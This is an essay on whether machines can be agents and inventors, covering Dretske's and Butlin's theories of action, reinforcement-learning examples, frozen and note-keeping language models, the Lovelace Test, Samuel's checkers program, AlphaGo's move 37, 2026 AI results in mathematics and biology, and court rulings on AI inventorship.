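Dretske started from a puzzle about people. A man walks into the kitchen and says he went because he wanted a beer and believed there was one in the fridge. A biologist could explain the same walk by nerve signals and contracting muscles without mentioning beer, so the belief seems to have nothing left to explain.

Dretske's solution was to distinguish two kinds of cause. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate them with a thermostat that somebody has connected to a garage door. On a warm afternoon, the heat bends a metal strip in the thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor that opens the door. Dretske calls this the triggering cause. The structuring cause explains why the thermostat is connected to the door at all, and so why this internal state leads to this movement. Perhaps the owner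 wanted to let the dog out in hot weather. Dretske argued that beliefs are structuring causes. Nerve signals trigger the man's walk, but what those signals indicate helps to explain why they lead to walking.

An internal state "indicates" something, in Dretske's sense, if the two reliably occur together. An unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew fast in its fifth year, though the tree does nothing with the information. Action requires more. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's theory as three conditions:

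1. Internal states of some type, R, are correlated with a feature of the environment, E.
2. The system learns to produce outputs of some type, B, when it is in an R-state.
3. It learns this partly because R-states are correlated with E.

A particular output of type B is then an action if an R-state causes it by the route that learning established.

Suppose a bird is pecking in a yard scattered with pellets of several colours, of which only the red ones taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet comes into view, which satisfies the first condition. Pecking in that state brings a tasty mouthful, so the link between the state and pecking grows stronger until the bird pecks only at the red pellets, which satisfies the second. The third condition holds because the link would not have formed if the state had occurred at random, since pecking in it would have been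 no more rewarding than pecking at any other time. Dretske was willing to say that the bird now believes there is a red pellet in front of it, and that this belief makes it peck.

A thermostat satisfies only the first condition. The curve of its metal strip indicates the temperature, and an engineer connected the strip to the boiler for that reason, but only the engineer had learned anything. Dretske's living example is the scarlet gilia, an American wildflower whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Some state inside the plant must be correlated with the season and set off the change, but no individual plant learned to do this, because natural selection favoured ancestors that already did it.

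Lockery and Stich doubted that Dretske had described human belief. They found that his sketch of learning fitted what neurobiologists knew about conditioning in animals but missed necessary features of mental representation in people. For instance, someone who reads that the cellar is flooded will stay out of it even if they have never been rewarded or punished for going down there. This is a good reason not to call the bird's state a belief in the full human sense, but a weak one for denying that the bird acts.

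### Why learning and not evolution or design

In *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, Dennett (1991) asked why the link between state and behaviour had to come from learning. Evolution or an engineer could establish the same link, and the animal or machine would then behave the same way in the same circumstances. An orb-weaving spider builds its first web without practice. It seems arbitrary to say that a bird acts when it does what it has learned but that the spider does nothing.

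One argument for requiring learning is that without it, thermostats and scarlet gilias would be agents. Butlin finds this unsatisfying, and it can persuade only people who are already sure that thermostats aren't agents. He makes a stronger case using Russell and Norvig's notion of autonomy, which means independence from the designer's knowledge. A thermostat's response reflects only what its engineer knew about heating, while the bird's response depends on a fact about this particular yard that was not in its genes.

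Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that agents must be able to learn because they must control what they do. For Räz, control means that the mechanism behind an agent's behaviour must be its own, and he thinks an agent can make a mechanism its own only by learning. On this view, newborn babies are not agents yet, but become agents by acting on the world and noticing what happens as a result.

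Räz tests the idea on a small learning program that plays a game of attack and defence. The attacker shows an arrow before each move left or right along a line, and the program defends by moving to the same point. The program starts with no information about what the arrows mean, but each successful block makes it more likely to answer the same arrow with the same move. A programmer could have written "right arrow, move right" instead. The defence would then have been perfect from the first round, but the programmer would have been in control of the program. As the program learns, its designers gradually hand control over to it. Räz notes that Dennett described such a handover in 2003, so Dennett thinks learning makes a difference, even if he would not make it a requirement.

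Learning never makes a machine fully independent of its designers, since they wrote the learning rule and chose what counts as success. They might even be able to build in most of what the machine would otherwise learn. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske, distinguishes acquiring a state that represents something from having a state that comes to represent something. On this view, designers could give a machine states that will predictably acquire their meaning once it is in use. For example, a factory could build a mechanical bird with the link from red pellets to pecking already in place, and the bird might come to have beliefs after a few meals. If so, Dretske's learning requirement excludes much less than he intended.

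Dretske himself drew the opposite conclusion. According to Butlin, he wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence must be a product of learning and an artificial thing is not. Neural networks don't fit this contrast well, because engineers make the network and the training procedure, but feedback sets the weights.

These replies show that learning changes where a system's knowledge comes from and how far its makers can foresee what it will do. But someone could accept all that and still count the spider as an agent, so none of the replies deals with that case.

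### Labels and rewards

"Learning" covers very different procedures. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input x with the correct output y. An unknown function f relates them, so that y = f(x), and training searches for a function h that approximates f. AlexNet, a 2012 program that helped start the current wave of AI, learned this way to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, it assigned a probability to every category. The training program compared these probabilities with the correct label, worked backwards through the network to find how much each weight had contributed to the error, and adjusted the weights to reduce it.

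In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards instead of being given the right answers. It receives a description of the current state, s, and outputs an action, a. It then receives a numerical reward, R, and a new state, s′, that depends partly on that action. The aim is to learn a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. DQN, a program that reached human-level play on Atari video games in 2015, received screen pixels, output joystick moves, and got its reward from the game score.

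A score carries less information than a label. A move may leave the score unchanged and still be the one that makes all the later points possible. DQN therefore estimates a quantity Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s, with a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. After each move it calculates the temporal-difference error:

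R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here a′ is the action that looks best in the new state. The first two terms, the reward just received and the discounted value of a′, add up to a revised estimate. The last term is the old estimate. If the difference is positive, things went better than expected, and the program raises Q(s, a) by a fraction of that difference.

Suppose that in a game a key opens a door, and going through the door earns 10 points, while picking up the key earns nothing. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects by half the error each time. The first time it goes through the door, the error is 10, so the value of that move rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the reward is still 0, but the best next move is now worth 5, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 and the value of picking up the key rises to 2.25. Picking up the key now gets some of the credit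 for the points, and with repetition the program will go for the key first.

### Learning what an output is good for

The philosopher Butlin noticed that AlexNet satisfies all three of Dretske's conditions. After training, a pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the network to give "panda" a high probability. Training established this causal link because of the correlation. By Dretske's theory, labelling the picture is therefore an action. Yet AlexNet isn't trying to bring anything about. Having the function of classifying pictures doesn't make it an agent, just as having the function of pumping blood doesn't make the heart one.

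AlexNet's answer for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training procedure compares each answer only with that picture's label. AlexNet therefore cannot learn to produce an output for its later effects. Butlin holds that a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, as a result of a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. Such a process uses information about how outputs change later inputs, and it works to promote some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode. By this definition, the program that learned to pick up the key is an agent and AlexNet is not.

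Psychologists draw a similar distinction between two kinds of conditioning. Lockery and Stich explain that Pavlov's dog got meat powder after the bell whatever it did, while a rat in an experimental box gets food only if it presses the lever when the light is on. The dog learned what follows the bell, while the rat learns what its own behaviour brings about. Only the rat's training has the structure that Butlin requires, though a dog has many other chances to learn what its behaviour can achieve.

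Butlin's definition excludes a robot programmed to run efficiently through one particular maze, because the robot learned none of its turns, even though they all serve to reach the exit. It also excludes a program that works out the best plan from a map its programmer supplied. It would presumably exclude a hand-written chess program too, even though that program makes decisions in the modest sense. Excluding the chess program contradicts Harari's premise that anything that makes decisions by itself is an agent.

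Some programs that learn from rewards also fail to qualify as agents. In a "multi-armed bandit" problem, a program faces something like a row of slot machines and has to find out which pays best. Pulling a lever doesn't change the machines, so the program has no effects on later inputs to exploit. A recommendation algorithm, Harari's favourite case, faces the same kind of problem if it learns only which video will hold a viewer right now and treats each showing separately. Another algorithm might learn from months of viewing that a certain video, unpopular today, gives people a taste that keeps them watching next week. Butlin could count the second algorithm as an agent but not the first, though Harari's story about hatred and engagement would fit either.

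The hardest case for Butlin is a network trained to mimic an agent. Engineers could record what a reinforcement learner does in every state and use supervised learning to train a second network to copy it. The two would behave identically, but Butlin counts only the original as an agent, because the consequences of the mimic's outputs never affected its training. He accepts that whether a system is an agent depends on its history as well as its present behaviour. For the same reason, he accepts that a perfect replica of a living adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first.

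Butlin's reason is that a history of feedback gives a system something to succeed or fail at. If a program repeats certain moves because they led to reward, the reward explains the moves, and a move that loses points counts as a mistake. This is a respectable way to explain behaviour, and biologists explain the heart in much the same way. But a person facing the two networks would have every reason to treat them alike, and people also learned much of what they know how to do by copying others.

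### A heater that cools

Suppose someone miswires a thermostat's heater so that switching it on cools the room. The target is 20 °C and the room is at 18 °C, so the thermostat switches the heater on. The room drops to 17 °C, the error grows from 2 degrees to 3, and the thermostat keeps the heater on. It has no way to detect that switching the heater on is making the room colder.

Now replace the thermostat with a reinforcement learner that gets a reward equal to minus the number of degrees between the room and the target. From its time with the working heater, it estimates that at 18 °C "on" is worth −1 and "off" is worth −2, so it also switches on. The room drops to 17 °C and the reward is −3. By its present estimates, the best action at 17 °C is worth −2. With γ at 0.9, the temporal-difference error is

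−3 + 0.9 × (−2) − (−1) = −3.8

If the step size is 0.5, the learner corrects the value of "on" by half of this, from −1 to −2.9. "Off", still at −2, now has the higher value, so the learner leaves the heater off the next time the room is at 18 °C. With a step size of 0.1, it would need three such experiences to change its choice. The room is still cold because this switch can't warm it, but the learner has stopped making it colder.

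If an engineer was satisfied with the learner and turned off its learning before the rewiring, its estimates stay frozen at −1 and −2. Every time the room is at 18 °C, it compares the two numbers, switches on and cools the room, just as the thermostat does.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, build a definition of agency on this kind of experiment. For them an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

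0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it heads left the chance is 0.3. Now someone moves the cheese, so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1. The two figures change places, and a mouse that has had the chance to find this out will head left.

A second experiment can show what the mouse wants. If the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to getting the cheese, the mouse should stop adjusting to changes in the ice, which would show that it cared about its position only as a means. It would still respond to changes in how to get the cheese. Assuming, among other things, that agents always respond in the best way, the researchers prove that a series of such experiments correctly identifies which parts of a system are decisions and which are the goals behind them.

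The definition correctly excludes objects that serve a purpose only by accident. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it will not adapt if somebody widens the pipe. Kenton and colleagues think that the test in *Agents and Devices*, which compares how well goals and mechanical rules predict behaviour, could misclassify such a rock as an agent because it is based only on what a system actually does.

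### Whether a frozen system is still an agent

The definitions agree about a system while it is learning. After its engineers freeze it, Butlin still counts it as an agent because its outputs result from the right kind of learning. On his view, a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does. He also considers a view on which an agent is anything that can currently learn to produce outputs for their instrumental value. On that view, an untrained system that acts at random would already be an agent, and it would stop being one when its engineers froze it.

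Kenton and colleagues say that a learned policy is generally not an agent once training is over, because it will no longer adapt, but that the training process is an agent. They treat the thermostat the same way. A thermostat by itself doesn't adapt to a heater that cools the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

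| System | Butlin | Present capacity | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not by itself, but an agent together with its design process |
| Learner before any training | Not yet an agent | Agent | Agent, if it would adapt |
| Learner in training | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Learner with frozen estimates | Agent | Not an agent | Not by itself, but an agent together with its training |

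The present-capacity view has trouble with people who can no longer learn normally. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of events, yet he still held conversations and did crosswords. He could also learn some physical skills, but it would be strange if his agency had depended on that ability.

The test in *Discovering Agents* is most useful to anyone who has to live in the room, because it predicts that the frozen learner will fail when the heater changes. Butlin's definition instead explains where the frozen learner's behavior came from.

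### What language models change after release

Most language models in use in late 2026 have frozen weights, but unlike the frozen learner, they can still adjust their output to recent results. Suppose an AI agent controls the heating by sending commands, and its log shows that the room cooled from 18 °C to 17 °C after it sent "on". The log is part of the model's context, the text it receives as input, so the model may well output "off" next time. It responds differently because its input has changed, not its weights, and training on a vast range of text has made it good at picking up such patterns.

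The context is lost when the task ends, so many products save notes. The agent writes "the heater switch is reversed" to a file, and the surrounding software adds it to the context of later sessions. If someone deletes the file, the agent will start by switching the heater on again. The notes don't change the model itself, so whether the system has learned depends on whether the file counts as part of it, much as the matchbox machine's adaptability depends on how one treats its beads.

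This makes the answer from *Discovering Agents* less clear for a language model than for the frozen heater controller, because the model's frozen weights can produce new behaviour when the consequences of its actions change. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They use Dennett's ladder, whose rungs, from lowest to highest, are adapting by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. For example, a species may grow thicker fur over many generations, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. MacDermott and colleagues think language models probably belong on the top rung, because they learned a great deal from human writing in training and users can teach them some things in the prompt. But a high rung doesn't guarantee good adaptation, so they also want to measure how fast and how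 well a system adapts, and to how many kinds of change.

Memory also matters in van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's definition of an agent as a system whose actions and goals always depend on its accessible history, its adaptive repertoire and its environment. In 2024 they judged that language models did not yet meet this definition, and suggested combining an agent architecture by Park and colleagues, which gave simulated characters a stored memory, with Coscientist, a system that planned and ran chemistry experiments. Present-day AI agents that keep notes and operate other programs look similar to that combination. But it is doubtful that these agents meet the part of the definition about goals, because a note about the heater changes what the agent does without changing its goal.

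Changing the weights during use is much harder. A network that trains on new material tends to lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. DQN had to train on each Atari game separately, and lost its ability to play one when it learned another. Researchers in continual learning try to prevent this, for instance by mixing old examples with new ones or protecting the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. In 2025 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built SEAL, in which a language model writes its own study notes on a text and then trains on them, which stores the content in its weights. Reinforcement learning rewards the notes that lead to better answers. SEAL still forgot earlier material as it made more updates.

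Developers also keep weights fixed because they test a model before release, and a model that kept changing could drift from the version they tested. Many recommendation systems, however, keep training on what users click. Harari's social media example is therefore a better case of a machine that changes by itself than later chatbots are.

### How reinforcement training changes the verdict

Butlin concluded in 2022 that language models such as GPT-3 were not agents in their basic form. They learn to predict the next word of existing texts, and a wrong guess has no effect on how the text continues. When people use such a model, each word it outputs becomes part of its next input. This resembles interaction, but the model's training did not teach it to exploit this. Some translation programs compare several complete sentences before they output one. Butlin did not think this made them agents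 either, because they choose the sentence for its probability rather than its effects.

He left open the possibility that a language model could be an agent. If it were good at predicting how a user will reply and could also evaluate where the conversation was going, it could choose its words to bring about a particular reply. Reinforcement learning can supply something like that evaluation. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to favour answers that human raters preferred.

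It is hard to say whether InstructGPT meets Butlin's definition. It received a prompt, gave an answer, got a score for it and went on to an unrelated prompt. If the whole answer counts as one output, this is the same kind of problem as the row of slot machines, and OpenAI's researchers did describe it as a bandit problem. If every word counts as an output, early words affect later inputs and the score comes at the end, as the definition requires. Butlin mentions InstructGPT but doesn't say separately whether it meets the definition.

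Training on long tasks removes most of the doubt. For example, developers now give a model a faulty program and let it search files, run tests and edit code for many steps, with a reward only if the program works at the end. Running the tests first shows which part is broken. This makes a successful repair more likely, even though it repairs nothing itself, and training will strengthen it for that reason, as it strengthened picking up the key. A model trained this way produces at least some of its outputs because of what they lead to, which is enough to meet the definition. It is therefore an agent by Butlin's criterion, and it remains one when the developers freeze its weights and sell access to it. The developers chose the reward, but the criterion does not require an agent to have chosen its own goal.

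### Models that help to build other models

Harari expects AI eventually to decide which new AIs to develop. Companies including Anthropic and OpenAI already have their models write and test code used to build later ones. OpenAI's figures for the research tasks that its agents complete on their own roughly show how far this has gone, but they can be misleading about who is in charge, because a model might write most of the code for an experiment that a researcher thought of, checked and could have cancelled.

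A model that writes training code for its successor doesn't learn by doing so, because its own weights stay the same and the successor is a different model. But the work is relevant to the idea that a simple agent gets much of its goal-directedness from the process that created it. If a thermostat's heater had cooled the room, the designer would have noticed and changed the design. If programs take over more of this testing and redesign, more of the adaptation will happen without people, even if each resulting model has frozen weights.

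### Where European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes AI from ordinary software by defining an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The system must do this for explicit or implicit objectives, and its outputs must be able to influence physical or virtual environments. The Act's preamble says the definition should not cover systems that carry out operations automatically by rules that people alone have defined, which excludes Harari's plain coffee machine.

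The European Commission published guidelines on the AI Act's definition of an AI system in February 2025. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The guidelines exclude basic data processing, such as sorting a database by fixed instructions, and very simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast. They also exclude some classical problem-solving programs, such as a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by hand-written rules of thumb. Such a program has learned nothing from data, even though it would beat most people.

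Even so, the Act can count a program that was never trained as an AI system. Besides machine learning, it accepts approaches that reason from knowledge written down by experts, so a medical program that draws conclusions from encoded facts can qualify.

The Act also doesn't require a system to keep learning. It says only that an AI system "may" exhibit adaptiveness after deployment, which the Commission's guidelines read as making adaptiveness optional. The definition therefore covers a language model with frozen weights as well as a recommender that retrains every hour. Although the frozen heater controller cools the room exactly as the thermostat does, it would probably be an AI system too, because its estimates came from training.

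## Inventing something new

Training gives a machine responses that nobody wrote into it, but people were arguing about whether machines could originate anything long before machines could be trained. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable calculating machine that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She warned readers not to exaggerate its powers, writing that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

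Her remark is commonly taken to mean either that a machine can never surprise the people who program it, or that they deserve the credit for whatever it produces, even if it surprises them. Lovelace almost certainly did not mean the first. Elsewhere in the notes she explained that nobody needs to have worked out a formula before the engine does, as long as somebody knows the series of operations. Her example was the Moon's motion. Astronomers had calculated about 295 numbers describing how the Moon strays from a simple orbit, but they agreed on only 101. If the engine had settled the rest, nobody would have known its answers beforehand. She did deny that it could discover mathematical relations that nobody had set it to work out.

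The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) discussed both readings in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He reported that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had guessed what they would do instead of calculating it carefully. He thought people denied this because they wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. For instance, someone can know all the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win.

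This refutes the first reading, but only because it is easy to surprise people. A pocket calculator can surprise anyone who has not done the sum. Turing expected his critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act of his own and was no credit to the machine. He answered that the same would be true if a person or a book had surprised him.

Turing asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by a teacher. If pupils still deserve credit for such work, perhaps a machine can deserve credit for work that its programmer made possible. He proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. He compared this process to evolution, with the program's structure corresponding to heredity, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. The comparison with teaching is weak in that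 a child already wants things, while a programmer also has to define what counts as success for the machine.

### A checkers program that beat its author

The dispute became more concrete when Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers, the game the British call draughts. It scored a position with a weighted sum:

value = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f measures some feature of the board, such as how many more pieces one side has, and each w is the weight that feature gets. Samuel gave the program the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features, some of them redundant. He did not specify how much each feature mattered or whether it was good or bad to have. After eight or ten hours of machine time, the program could play better than Samuel.

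Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used game-playing programs to argue against the belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. He explained that the simplest of these programs give fixed weights to the features of a game, so an opponent finds their play rigid. A learning program periodically reviews its past games and works out which weights would have correlated best with winning, so tricks that used to beat it may stop working. Wiener accepted that the list of features stayed fixed, but he still held that these machines showed originality in their tactics and even in their strategy, and that they had escaped the completely effective control of their makers.

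Samuel disagreed in the same journal, *Science*, that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces his argument that a machine has no will and, apart from occasional malfunctions, puts out only what has been put into it. He wrote that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. He thought that believing otherwise required believing either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

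The two men agreed on what the program did, and Samuel knew that he had not chosen the final weights. But the weights follow from the rules, the features and the games played, and he counted whatever follows from the input as already "put in". By that standard, later geometers discovered nothing new when they proved theorems from Euclid's axioms, because the axioms already contained them. Samuel's other point is stronger. If the program comes to favour positions with more room to move, it does so because that helps it win, and Samuel chose winning as its goal. This is a good argument that the program has no will of its own, but it does not show that the strategy was Samuel's, since he could not have played it.

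Samuel's choice between magic and illusion is also a weak refutation, because a compatibilist can reject both. He held to his position in later comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's (Samuel, 1981). There he quoted Wiener's view from the early 1950s that machines posed no danger from an independent will, only from human stupidity built into them, and wrote that this conclusion was still valid even though computers had become far more complex.

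Neither side should make too much of the checkers program's 1962 win against Robert Nealey. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the program's fame, which came partly from that win, left people with the false impression that checkers was solved, and researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years.

### Boden's kinds of creativity

Samuel and Wiener had no definition of originality that could have clarified their disagreement. The British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden supplied one in *The Creative Mind* (1990). For her, a creative idea is new, surprising and valuable, and it can be new in two senses. An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the one who has it, and historically creative if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. A schoolgirl who works out for herself that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees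 is psychologically but not historically creative.

Boden also distinguished three ways of arriving at an idea:

- *Combining* puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as a poet does who compares a marriage to a ship. Harari's coffee machine with its invented drink probably belongs here.
- *Exploring* finds something new within an accepted set of rules, which Boden called a conceptual space. Most good chess games and most new theorems are of this kind.
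- *Transforming* changes the rules themselves, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Nineteenth-century mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and arrived at new geometries.

Samuel's program explored the space by finding weights that Samuel had not known, within a formula it could not change. A program that could add features to its own list would have come closer to transforming the space, though somebody would still have written the rule for adding them.

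These definitions describe the product and how it came about, but they don't settle who or what deserves credit. Boden thought that whether a computer could *really* be creative, or only produce ideas that look creative, was a philosophical question that no program's achievements would settle.

### The Lovelace Test

Three American researchers tried to turn the question of credit into an experiment. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), complained that programmers who attempted Turing's test of conversation had merely built programs that trick people. As *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) lists the conditions, an artificial agent passes their alternative if:

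1. it produces some output;
2. the output results from processes that the agent could repeat;
3. its designer cannot explain how it produced the output.

The second condition rules out a lucky hardware fault. The third is where the trouble lies, because everything depends on what counts as explaining.

If a complete record of the calculation counts as an explanation, no ordinary program can pass the original Lovelace Test, because a designer with the code, the input and enough time can always follow the steps. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, notes that people think the original test is unbeatable. This did not worry Bringsjord, who told Vice in 2014 that engineers know almost exactly what to expect from their systems. He also said that if intelligence includes the most self-determining sort of free will, it is extremely hard to see how machines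 could achieve it.

But if an explanation has to be something a person can grasp, modern neural networks pass far too easily because their weights are hard to interpret, and the test measures the designer's ignorance. Turing once wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anybody to predict its replies from earlier ones. That program fails the test because he could explain it, but a version too tangled for him to follow would pass without being any more inventive. A system that passed this year might also fail next year, without changing, because researchers had got better at interpreting its weights. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, calls the test insightful but rather abstract.

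Riedl's version is easier to run. A human judge asks for a story or a picture that meets certain constraints, such as a story in which a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. If the result is acceptable, the judge sets a harder challenge, and the machine's score is the average number of challenges it passes per judge. Researchers can use these scores to compare two systems, but the test does not address Lovelace's question, because the judge supplies part of the idea and nobody checks where the rest came from.

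### Move 37

The best-known candidate for a machine invention is a move that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played in a Go match against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Professionals usually avoid such a move so early because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the side, and some commentators thought it was a mistake. Lee spent well over ten minutes on his reply and went on to lose the game.

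AlphaGo had first learned from millions of positions in human games to estimate how likely a person was to play each move. For move 37, the estimate was about one in ten thousand. If AlphaGo had only been imitating people, it would almost certainly have played elsewhere. But it had also played many games against versions of itself, and learned from them to estimate who would win from a given position. During the match it searched through possible continuations and found that move 37 led to good positions.

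In Boden's terms, AlphaGo's move is exploration, and probably historically creative. No one at DeepMind chose the move or was a strong enough player to have found it. Whether it was also a transformation depends on how one defines the space. AlphaGo did not alter the rules of Go, but it broke with what professionals had taught each other about good play, and many have since changed how they play. The result of the Lovelace Test depends, as usual, on what counts as an explanation. The engineers could explain the move in general terms, as above, but could not have given the kind of reason a Go teacher would give.

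AlphaGo's makers gave it a single fixed goal and a score that showed clearly whether it had won, but research rarely has both a fixed goal and a clear measure of success.

### Mathematics and enzymes in 2026

Mathematics comes closest to offering a clear test of invention, because a proof is either valid or not, but a correct answer may not be new. Most problems in FrontierMath, an AI test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, have answers that their authors already know, so a model that solves one has at most found something new to itself. Open problems are a better test. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website listing those still unsolved.

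In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind system on 700 questions that the site marked as open. The system checked its own answers and discarded most of them. Human experts then graded 200 of the remaining answers and found 137 fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were valid only on a reading that made the question trivial, usually because Erdős had worded it loosely. For most of the other 13, a solution already existed in the literature. The researchers concluded that many of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. They also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training data without any sign of where it came from.

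OpenAI has since worked on a larger scale, and on 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, and OpenAI warned that the other results could contain errors. A Lean proof rules out the mistakes that spoiled most of the Erdős answers, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant by the question and isn't a trivial reading of it. A Lean proof also can't show that the result is new. One manuscript claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a question about geometry that a British mathematician raised in the mid-20th century, so the model did not come up with that question itself.

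Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, considers inventing something new the important difference. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI systems had begun to tackle unproved conjectures but would have to come up with breakthrough conjectures of their own to match human intelligence, which he called "much harder" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). One reason is that developers can reward a model for a valid proof because a program can check it, but nobody has a program that can check whether a conjecture is worth years of work.

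Producing conjectures is not hard. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz, a mathematician at the University of Houston, wrote a program called Graffiti that made conjectures about networks of points and lines. Several mathematicians, including Erdős, worked on these conjectures, but Fajtlowicz had to write rules to throw out the dull ones. So Hassabis is right about *good* conjectures, but his point sets a standard for great science, not for agency, because most working mathematicians have never posed a breakthrough conjecture and are certainly agents.

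Biology has no proof checker like Lean to settle arguments. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's scientists had asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents then searched a database for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists use to edit genes.

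People set this task, but it was unusually open because the agents had to work out for themselves what was interesting. People also did the laboratory experiments. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* adds that Anthropic claimed credit only for finding the pattern beside the enzyme, and acknowledged that earlier research had already identified the enzyme itself. Nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it can edit anything, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work.

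Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years and found the pattern more than a year earlier. The group had not published the work, but it had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' transcripts and that its biologists could not access them, as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports. There is no established evidence that Mestre's work played any part.

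Boden's distinction helps to separate whether the finding was new to history from whether it was new to Claude. If Mestre's account of his own work is correct, it was not new to history, whatever happened inside Claude. If Anthropic's denial is also correct, the finding may still have been new to Claude, which is what matters to someone who wants to know what the system can do. One can usually settle this question for a person by asking what they had read, but a language model's training data is enormous and mostly secret, so outsiders have to take the company's word. The Irish Times notes a similar worry about OpenAI, after a leading mathematician pointed out that he had been using its AI to work on a problem the company then claimed to have solved.

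### Who may be an inventor

A patent application has to name an inventor, and the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler made patent offices decide whether an AI system could be the inventor. In 2018 and 2019 he filed applications in several countries for a food container and a flashing emergency light, and named DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the inventor. He insisted that DABUS had invented both by itself.

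In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court ruled against Thaler because American patent law defines an inventor as an "individual", and the judges held that Congress meant a human being. They expressly declined to consider the nature of invention. In December 2023 the UK Supreme Court also ruled against him, holding that an inventor must be a natural person under the Patents Act 1977. It rejected his argument that he owned the inventions because he owned the machine. The UK judges remarked that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had said that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool.

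The US Patent and Trademark Office has since made that the normal way to apply. Its guidance of November 2025, which replaced a version from the year before, classes AI systems as instruments that human inventors use, like laboratory equipment or research databases. An inventor must conceive the invention, which American courts define as forming in one's mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. A chemist who has such an idea can be the inventor no matter how much AI she used to reach it. The outcome is less clear if she types a vague request and the system returns a finished molecule, because there may be nobody who conceived it and therefore nobody who can patent it.

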